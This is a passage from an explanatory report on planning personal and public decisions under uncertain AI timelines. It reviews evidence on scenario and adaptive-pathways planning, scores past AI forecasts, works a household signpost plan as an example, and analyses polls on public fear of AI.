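Both methods have spread, but that does not show that they work. *10 years of adaptive pathways planning*, a review by Haasnoot and colleagues, examined 238 papers on adaptive pathways and found case studies in 167. Local stakeholders took part in 68 of these, but that does not mean that a plan followed. The review also cites a survey of 61 coastal regions that found studies resembling pathways in only eight. The review reports that the method speeds up adaptation and generates new ideas. But Haasnoot helped to invent the method, and the team judged its effect on decisions mostly from their own experience and planning documents.

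Some experimental evidence suggests that the way planners present uncertainty can change what people choose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The experiment could not show that they chose better, and critics of maximin usually object that it gives too much attention to worst cases.

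Other evidence is thin. Phadnis (2017) called evidence on how scenario planning affects managers' thinking "almost nonexistent" and found only three earlier experiments, all on students. Two tested whether scenarios change people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* also reports a shortage of research, and adds that well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy when the organisation using them has no real role for them. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, note a related criticism that the methods do not fully reflect the circumstances of real decisions.

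The Thames plan is better evidence that officials can adapt a plan when conditions shift. They checked their signposts, found that one had changed, and brought a deadline forward by 15 years. Nobody will know for decades whether London ends up safer, or spends less, than it would have with a conventional plan. For now, the case for these methods rests mainly on their logic and on simulations.

### Advice for disputed AI timelines

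RAND applied similar reasoning to AI in April 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI systems will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

The review advises governments and other decision-makers to use forecasts to identify plausible futures that would matter a great deal and be hard to cope with, instead of trying to settle on a date. They should prepare for these futures even if they seem unlikely, as defence planners do for attacks. They should prioritise measures that are useful on any AI timeline, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems, and state which policies make sense only if AI advances fast and which only if it advances slowly. They should also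 ask how a forecast depends on their own actions, since a 20 percent chance of some event is little help to someone who does not know whether a policy would change it.

When to act depends on the issue. Governments should base security measures on the capabilities AI systems have demonstrated, without waiting for the systems to be widely used. They can wait for observed changes in jobs and pay before helping workers, but they must build the means of delivering that help in advance. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment, and the general direction in which forecasts have moved, more robust signals than specific dates, which they rate lowest along with forecasts of economic impact.

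They recommend concrete signposts, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or largely automating more than half of AI research. They also warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other remarkable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy, and people dispute what a threshold means even as AI crosses it. These recommendations are consistent if crossing a threshold starts a review of the plan. An individual also has some reason to decide the first small step in advance, because bad news about one's own job is easy to explain away.

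How much to prepare for fast progress is a matter of judgment. Being unprepared could be disastrous, while preparing early may only look premature. But Sarma and colleagues point out that this argument can justify almost any expense, and that money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. They also concede that if AI reaches this level within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation may come too late. They conclude that work should start at once and that yearly assessments would be too slow.

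### A plan for one household

RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* tested the water district's existing plan against a wider range of futures and identified what to monitor, without designing rival strategies. This modest scope makes it a convenient model for an individual. A person who is broadly content with their present plans can do a rough version in an afternoon.

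Take a forty-year-old accounts clerk with a partner, a child and a mortgage. The plan is to stay in the job, save normally for retirement and pay off the house. The couple spend £3,000 a month, of which the partner's pay covers £1,500, and have £9,000 in accessible savings. Here is how the plan does in the four futures of the savings table:

- **Slow change:** the plan works.
- **Wage collapse:** if the clerk loses the job, savings last 9,000 ÷ 1,500 = 6 months. The plan fails if finding new work takes longer.
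- **Shared abundance:** the plan works, though some of the saving was unnecessary.
- **Catastrophe:** the plan fails, but so would any other household plan.

The couple can therefore focus on the wage collapse. If they cut their spending by £500 a month, their current savings would last nine months. If they save that £500 each month, they will have £18,000 after a year and a half, enough to last 18 months. They spend £500 less a month in every future, but if change is slow, they still have the money later.

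The clerk also needs a next step, such as an 18-month evening course in another occupation. Losing the job would be a poor signpost for starting the course, just as a flood would be for raising a wall, because it would come too late. A fall in hiring should come earlier. The limits in the list below are invented, so anyone copying it would have to adjust them.

| What to check | When in 2027 | What prompts a review | First step |
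|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts for clerks within commuting distance | January, April, July, October | A third fewer than a year earlier, at two checks running | Enrol on the course |
| Whether the employer replaces clerks who leave | January, July | Two leave and nobody replaces them | Apply elsewhere |
| Official figures on clerks' pay | April | Pay lags behind prices for two years | Save harder |
| Laws on pensions and income support | October | A new law changes what the household would receive | Recalculate savings |
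| An independent summary of what AI can do | January, July | Firms like the employer let AI do a clerk's whole job | Check adverts monthly |

Requiring two bad counts of job adverts in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. If a single check gives a false alarm one time in five, and the errors are independent, two in a row will do so only one time in 25. Suppose adverts begin to fall two years before the jobs disappear. With quarterly checks, a decline that starts just after one check shows up three months later, and the next check confirms it at six months, leaving 18 months, just enough for the course. With yearly checks, confirmation could take the whole two years.

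The list also limits how much time the clerk spends following AI. If the first two checks take 15 minutes each time and the others take an hour, the clerk spends five and a half hours on them in 2027. Following AI news for half an hour a day would take more than 180 hours. The list omits extinction forecasts because no likely change in them would alter this household's plan.

Other people need different lists. Someone thinking of working on AI safety might check once a year whether companies have adopted results from projects they could join. A freelancer outside the United States who relies on an American AI model could ask the supplier for alerts about suspensions like the one in June 2026.

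### Strategies for people with little time

Many people won't do even the analysis that a short table requires. *Second-Order Decisions* (Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) describes ways to reduce this burden by deciding beforehand how to decide. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) summarises these strategies, several of which suit choices about AI.

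A standing rule settles future cases in advance. A saver might pay a fixed share of income into a pension and never change it within a month of reading alarming news. Rules are easy to follow but sometimes give the wrong result. This one would delay a saver who had a good reason to move quickly. A presumption is looser than a rule. A clerk might assume that her job will last and drop that assumption only when a signpost indicates otherwise.

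The clerk could take a small, reversible step by trying one module of the course before paying for the rest. Picking means choosing arbitrarily, for example by tossing a coin. That is reasonable when the options are nearly equal, as normal and hard saving are when the chance of a wage collapse is near 18 percent.

Delegation ranges from asking for advice to handing over the decision. Workers can delegate to a trade union, for example, which may follow hiring more closely than any member could. People can also delegate to an AI system, but Benk and Sokol describe how this may go wrong. A hiker in fog asks a tool for the faster path and takes it. The path has no trees to shelter under, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The tool answered correctly, but the hiker had asked the wrong question. Someone who asks an AI system which career will pay best should first consider whether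 pay is what they most want to protect.

### What an individual cannot copy

The clerk has no simulation model. Simple arithmetic shows how long savings would last, but not how several problems would interact. If wages collapsed, the partner's pay might halve as well. In that case, even after cutting their spending and doubling their savings, the couple would be short by £1,750 a month, and the money would last about ten months instead of 18. Thousands of other clerks might take the same course, which would push down pay in the new occupation.

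A government can also diversify. It can pay for both conservation and desalination, or hold land at two sites, and share any losses among millions of taxpayers. An individual has less room to do this, with only one working life and usually one home. Couples get some protection from working in different occupations, and savers from investing in many countries, but nobody can train for five careers to guard against losing one.

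The table may leave out the future that actually happens. Even professional analysts face this problem, since the 23,508 Colorado futures varied only what they had thought to include. Military planners reduce the problem by appointing a separate team to try to defeat their plan. A household can ask a friend with very different views on AI to describe how its plan might fail. Accessible savings and low fixed costs also help with many problems that nobody foresaw.

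Signposts can be accurate but slow. In one illustration from the Colorado work, a planner in 2012 sees a 25 percent chance of a severe decline in supply, which then happens. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the futures in which supply does not decline, but is still not certain how bad the decline is. With AI, events could instead move faster than anyone can respond. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI might displace workers so suddenly and widely that retraining and changing jobs no longer help. The clerk's evening course would then be useless, and the couple would have to rely on whatever they had saved before the adverts began to fall.

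## The record of AI forecasts

The clerk's quarterly checks give enough warning only if clerks' jobs take about two years to disappear, which is a forecast. Anyone who plans around AI has to assume something about its speed, and enough past predictions can now be checked to show which assumptions were good.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts were more accurate. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. When they promised something in six months, a person who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

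| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
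| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most on both tests. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of that scenario's pace.

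Todd traces the early errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd guessed that it would slow partway back to the older trend, but it did not. Todd also misread test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, so the next equal step is to 8 percent, not 6.

One of the contestants scored these forecasts, and the measures aren't independent, because better models raise both test scores and revenue. Progress also accelerated during the 18 months, which makes the forecasters who guessed high look better. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

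AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that collects the most prominent bold predictions about AI, reports a worse record. By September, only one of the five predictions it had settled had come true. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence prove little. They also don't contradict Todd much, since the website counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss.

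### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which covers a longer period, put 172 questions to its participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and argument, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The experts' median probability of near or complete extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

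Since then, 38 of the short-range questions have come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute has checked them. Both groups had thought it unlikely that AI would progress as much as it did.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
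| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome favours whichever group thought it more likely, by the ratio of the two groups' probabilities. The Olympiad result therefore favours the experts by 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but that calculation assumes the results were independent, and all four came from the same improvement in language models. The experts deserve more trust on the speed of AI, but by much less than a factor of 65.

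That advantage did not extend to other subjects, and across all 38 questions the two groups scored almost the same. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so technology does not always arrive sooner than forecasters expect. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

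Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Someone with no time to study AI can therefore do about as well as a good forecaster by looking up the trend and extending it a year or two. The rule doesn't help with events that have no trend, such as extinction.

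### One forecaster's dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of what people do with their minds. In December 2024 the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic defined it as a system able to do 95 percent of the remote work that existed in 2022, and gave a median arrival date of 2027. On the basis of that forecast, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024) advises people to "speedrun everything". For example, someone planning to spend a year at an ordinary technology firm to qualify for a job at an AI company should consider applying to the AI company at once.

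On 12 February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median forecast to the end of 2029. The predictions for 2025 had expected slightly too much progress, and the progress had affected the world less than expected. On 17 November 2026 the median returned to about the end of 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The main reason was a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, on how far AI had sped up research inside Anthropic. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence. Jurkovic now thinks that most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that will produce results too late, and that they should spend the next 6 to 12 months persuading AI companies or the California government to pause or sharply slow development.

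A hypothetical teacher who wants to move into AI policy treats each median forecast as a deadline. In December 2024 the teacher turns down a two-year master's degree starting in September 2025, because only a few months would remain to use it after graduating. The teacher also leaves the pension scheme, which Jurkovic had not suggested. In February 2026 there seem to be nearly four years left, so the teacher rejoins the scheme and enrols on the degree for September. In November 2026 the deadline is 13 months away and the degree has more than 18 months to run, so the teacher drops out and leaves the scheme again.

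The teacher has paid one term's fees and has no degree. If the employer was adding £200 a month to the pension, the teacher also permanently lost £2,800 in contributions during the first 14-month gap. If the teacher had started the degree in 2025 and ignored the revisions, it would finish in summer 2027, before the earliest of the three dates.

It was reasonable for Jurkovic to revise, since a forecaster who never does is ignoring evidence, and other forecasts have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, held a median of 2027 for AGI until early 2025 and then moved it to 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for a different milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That milestone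 is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median wait for AGI was 50 years in 2020. By February 2026 the median date was 2033, but that was two years later than it had been a year before, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

Some of Jurkovic's advice from 2024 was sound under all three dates, including looking after one's health, staying adaptable and thinking through several possible futures. The teacher went wrong on the choices that were hard to reverse and depended on a date.

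### Where the estimates stand

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gave up the view that superintelligence was most of a decade away, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil argued for slower progress in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Patel's podcast. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed than either, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis changed his forecast from "five to 10 years" in December 2025 to 2028 or 2029 the following October. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored, gives the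 median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Who | When in 2026 | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Nikola Jurkovic | November | AI does 95% of the remote work of 2022, if nobody slows down | Median: end of 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
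| Dwarkesh Patel | November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November | Full automation of work | Median: 2040 (and a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May | AI outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Median: 2050 |

AI forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines doing all jobs. Asking about the same event in different words can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But when the definition is fixed, people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree.

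A separate dispute is about how soon capable AI will change ordinary life. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think the effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than it does on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known charts would predict. That finding covers only a few months and is weak evidence about Anthropic, which had not released comparable data. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and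 More Like a Normal Technology*, asks why the growth and job losses haven't appeared, given that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right.

A lag would give the clerk time between hearing that AI can do the work and losing the job, but it may not last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and employers would have to reorganise much less around a system that could do a whole job unaided. Either way, job adverts for clerks are a better guide to the clerk's prospects than a FrontierMath score.

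### What nobody can score yet

A forecast can be scored only if it defines the event and sets a deadline. Forecasts of test results and revenue can easily do both, as can a forecast of AGI that defines the term. The annual *State of AI Report* scores its own predictions, and by Lee's account it gave itself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the past year. Its newest list ends with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI, so readers may still disagree in a year about whether that prediction came true.

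Forecasts of extinction are harder to test than other forecasts because, as Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)*, waiting for the result is no use to anyone. Survival is also only weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose a person finds two forecasters equally credible, one who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and one who gives practically zero. If everyone is alive in ten years, the person's trust in the second forecaster should rise only from 50 to about 53 percent, because the first gave survival a 90 percent chance and the second nearly 100.

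One way around this is to forecast smaller disasters as well. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters are common enough to observe, so they could show whether the estimates for larger ones deserve any trust. The systems currently put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. One of these AI systems won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, but the contest's questions would be settled within months. The same article describes a study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events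 60 days away. That result is impressive, but it covers forecasts of less than a year, and the saver's pension is thirty years away.

Forecasts about the future shape of society are harder to check than forecasts of revenue, but easier to check than forecasts of extinction. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030 and include how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of American output comes from software. The answers will provide some evidence about whether wages are collapsing, but not about whether people are living well.

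### Véliz's objection

Carissa Véliz calls our record of predicting disruptive technology "abysmal" and thinks people should give AI forecasts far less attention. *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) advises people to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who gains if others believe it.

Véliz also treats the wide spread of the estimates as a reason to distrust them, but some of that spread comes from comparing answers to different questions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares a 30.5 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, from a group of nine forecasters, with the tournament superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100. Those are different events with deadlines a century apart. Disagreement is also a poor test of whether forecasts are informative. On mathematics,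 forecasters broadly agreed that progress would be slow, and hardly anyone foresaw what happened. On test scores, the tournament's two groups disagreed, and one was measurably more accurate. Both groups also did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the third percentile of the tournament.

Forecasters' motives do not settle whether their forecasts are reliable either. Company leaders have more to gain from excitement about AI than almost anybody, yet their forecasts were the closest in Todd's scoring. They see unreleased models and decide what to build. Véliz makes a stronger argument in Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, which is that predictions about society, unlike weather forecasts, can bring about what they describe. If customers believe that AI will soon do most office work, they buy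 it, and the revenue forecast comes true. Hassabis has admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. But a bystander can still learn what to expect from a forecast that comes true because its author is working to make it true, just as they can from a builder's completion date.

Véliz's argument is strongest on extinction, where nobody has a track record and short-range accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the risk. Yet even there, Véliz judges the superforecasters "probably closer" to the truth. That group underestimated AI progress the most, which doesn't show they are wrong about extinction but does remove one reason to prefer their view. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast episode from The Maybe, Véliz recommends preparing instead of predicting. This is good advice, but people who can't prepare for everything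 still need some idea of what is likely.

### Planning for a spread of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. Informed people disagree too much for any narrow range to be reasonable, and most of them hold wide ranges themselves. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives a one-in-ten chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all mental tasks will arrive after 2050, with a median of 2030. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years. Jurkovic's two-year revisions are small compared with these ranges.

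Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65 percent chance of being wrong. Ord adds that a wide range does not justify picking whichever date one likes, or waiting for certainty, which will probably come only with the events themselves.

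Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared, while keeping some projects that take years to produce results. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value and is still a better choice than a quicker project worth half as much. The same reasoning applies to a doctorate or a large career change. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Ord also suggests that people who take late dates seriously spend less time on daily AI news.

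A person whose options are close in value still has to decide whose range to believe. If the book is worth twice as much as the quicker project, it is the better choice only if the chance of its coming too late is below 50 percent. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a five-year project started in 2026 would more likely than not come too late. If the book were worth three times as much, it would be the better choice until that chance passed two-thirds. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, moved its dates earlier again in November.

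Most private plans are less sensitive. A 55-year-old might expect to retire in 2037, and Kokotajlo's distribution leaves a 24 percent chance that AI of this kind will not have arrived by then. In the savings table, any chance above about 14 percent was enough to rule out stopping contributions, so even a forecaster known for expecting AI soon gave this saver a reason to continue them.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies a similar test to plans for reducing the danger. Superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but not the most likely case, so a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it collapses when 2027 passes without superintelligence. For the second case, Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that people absorbed by the danger agree in advance to reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. Valentine could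 not say exactly what "much as it did" would mean, and without a definition it will be easy to decide that the great change is still imminent. Anyone who likes the idea should write down now what they expect to see by 2028, in terms a sceptical friend could check.

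## Surveys and survey experiments on how people respond to AI warnings

Most people hear about AI's dangers from the news and will never compare forecasters' distributions as Ord does. Pollsters have asked many thousands of them what they think about these dangers. The answers matter to someone planning their life, because other people's beliefs affect which laws pass and how crowded a profession or university course becomes. There is much less research on how people act after hearing a warning, and some of the results are not what economists would expect.

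### Why polls on extinction disagree

Polls that asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity in the year to September 2026 produced figures from 27 to 73 percent. In the best known, the research firm Public First surveyed adults online for Politico just after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed about two weeks later. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes an earlier poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the largest survey, which YouGov conducted for Anthropic (2026), rogue AI came last among the 20 possible harms listed, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

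| Poll | When | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 2,064 adults | 13–15 September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (17%), or the risk is significant (20%) or moderate (26%) | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
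| Anthropic, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | 1 November–11 December 2025 | At least somewhat worried about rogue AI | 27% |

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 percent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That sounds stronger than the answers people gave. The largest of the three groups behind that figure saw only a moderate risk, and people disagree about what probability "moderate" means. Someone who puts the chance at 3 percent could call it moderate, given what is at stake, or low.

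The other direct questions used different thresholds. Quinnipiac counted respondents who were only somewhat concerned, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a risk they consider small. The Argument counted respondents who called extinction likely, which, read strictly, means a chance above 50 percent. None of these answers is a probability, so comparing them with Evan Hubinger's 10 percent doesn't show that the public is more frightened than the experts.

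Anthropic's figure needs more explanation, because its threshold for counting someone as worried was also low. Respondents flagged the harms that personally concerned them and then rated each on a five-point scale, and anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" counted. Anthropic limited people to three choices when it asked about their hopes, but they could flag as many fears as they liked, so they did not have to leave out rogue AI to make room for others.

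The 36-point gap between Anthropic's figure and Politico's probably arises partly because Anthropic asked about personal worry and Politico asked about the size of the risk. Many drivers would call the risk of a crash moderate without worrying about it on the way to work. The format also matters, because people generally tick fewer items on a long list than they would agree to if asked about each in turn. Politico's question was only about the destruction of humanity, and three of the possible answers counted towards the 63 percent.

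YouGov also finished its interviews about nine months before Jacob Coxon resigned, but this difference in timing probably explains less of the gap than the wording does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls from 2023 and 2025 in which around 60 percent of people already said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Those polls were not limited to the United States, so the comparison is rough.

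Public First also questioned more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of the six countries, including the United States, between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk and between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. On average, 12 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17 percent of Americans.

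### How far opinion has moved

Measuring whether people are becoming more worried requires a question that stays the same from year to year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the percentage of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The Pew Research Center has asked this question since 2021, most recently of 3,488 adults on 22 to 28 June 2026.

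| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise came between 2022, when the overall figure was still 38 percent, and 2023. Between those two surveys, ChatGPT came into wide use and AI researchers and company heads issued several public warnings about extinction, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the rise was due to the warnings and how much to ChatGPT. The overall share has hardly changed since, but concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

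Americans noticed the warnings of September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 39 percent, compared with 36 percent in August, a difference that could easily be chance in polls this small. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Neither question was about extinction, so fear of extinction may have risen more.

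Fear of extinction from AI has changed most clearly along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. The Politico poll shows a smaller gap in the same direction, with 72 percent on the left and 61 percent on the right seeing at least a moderate risk. Both groups had the same evidence about AI, so evidence alone can't explain why only liberals' views changed. People who share their political allies' view of the danger therefore have some reason to check how they came to hold it.

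### Wide agreement and low priority

The share of people who want to slow AI down depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. Politico's poll offered a pause or continued development, and in the United States 48 percent chose the pause, 31 percent chose continued development, and 22 percent did not know. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause across the six countries ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain.

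In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent called slowing down a good thing and 13 percent called it a bad one. But in Anthropic's survey, only 27 percent put slowing AI among the three best ways to make it benefit humanity, while 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent chose putting safety ahead of growth.

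Answers about the trade-off between AI safety and foreign competition depend just as much on wording. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of other countries, 73 percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead. When Public First asked whether the United States should keep its lead even at some risk, nearly half of Donald Trump's voters said yes.

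Few people treat AI as an urgent issue. In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters named it as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI off their list. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Some of them may believe that nothing can be done. Others may have ticked "likely" without much thought, or may have used their two choices for more immediate concerns, such as paying rent. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

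AI ranks much higher among people's worries when survey questions mention a particular harm than when they cover AI in general. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which AI as a general topic ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People seem to think of AI mainly as something that makes their existing worries worse. Someone deciding whether to write to a politician about AI can expect many neighbours to agree with the letter, but probably few to have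 written one themselves.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

Job loss was the most common worry about AI in every state in Anthropic's survey. Sixty-four percent of respondents worried about it, compared with 56 percent who feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. In Pew's survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent.

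Just over 10 percent of American workers were afraid of losing their own job to AI in December 2025, according to *Worker survey*, an account of two studies by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. But 60 percent expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. Both groups could be right if AI removed one job in ten in most industries, because a majority of workers would then see cuts around them while a tenth lost their own jobs. If the cuts were much deeper, many of those who feel safe would be mistaken.

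The 10 percent was double the previous year's figure, and the rise was steepest among the most educated. In December 2024, nobody with a doctorate or professional degree reported this fear. A year later, 14 percent of those with doctorates and more than 11 percent of those with professional degrees did.

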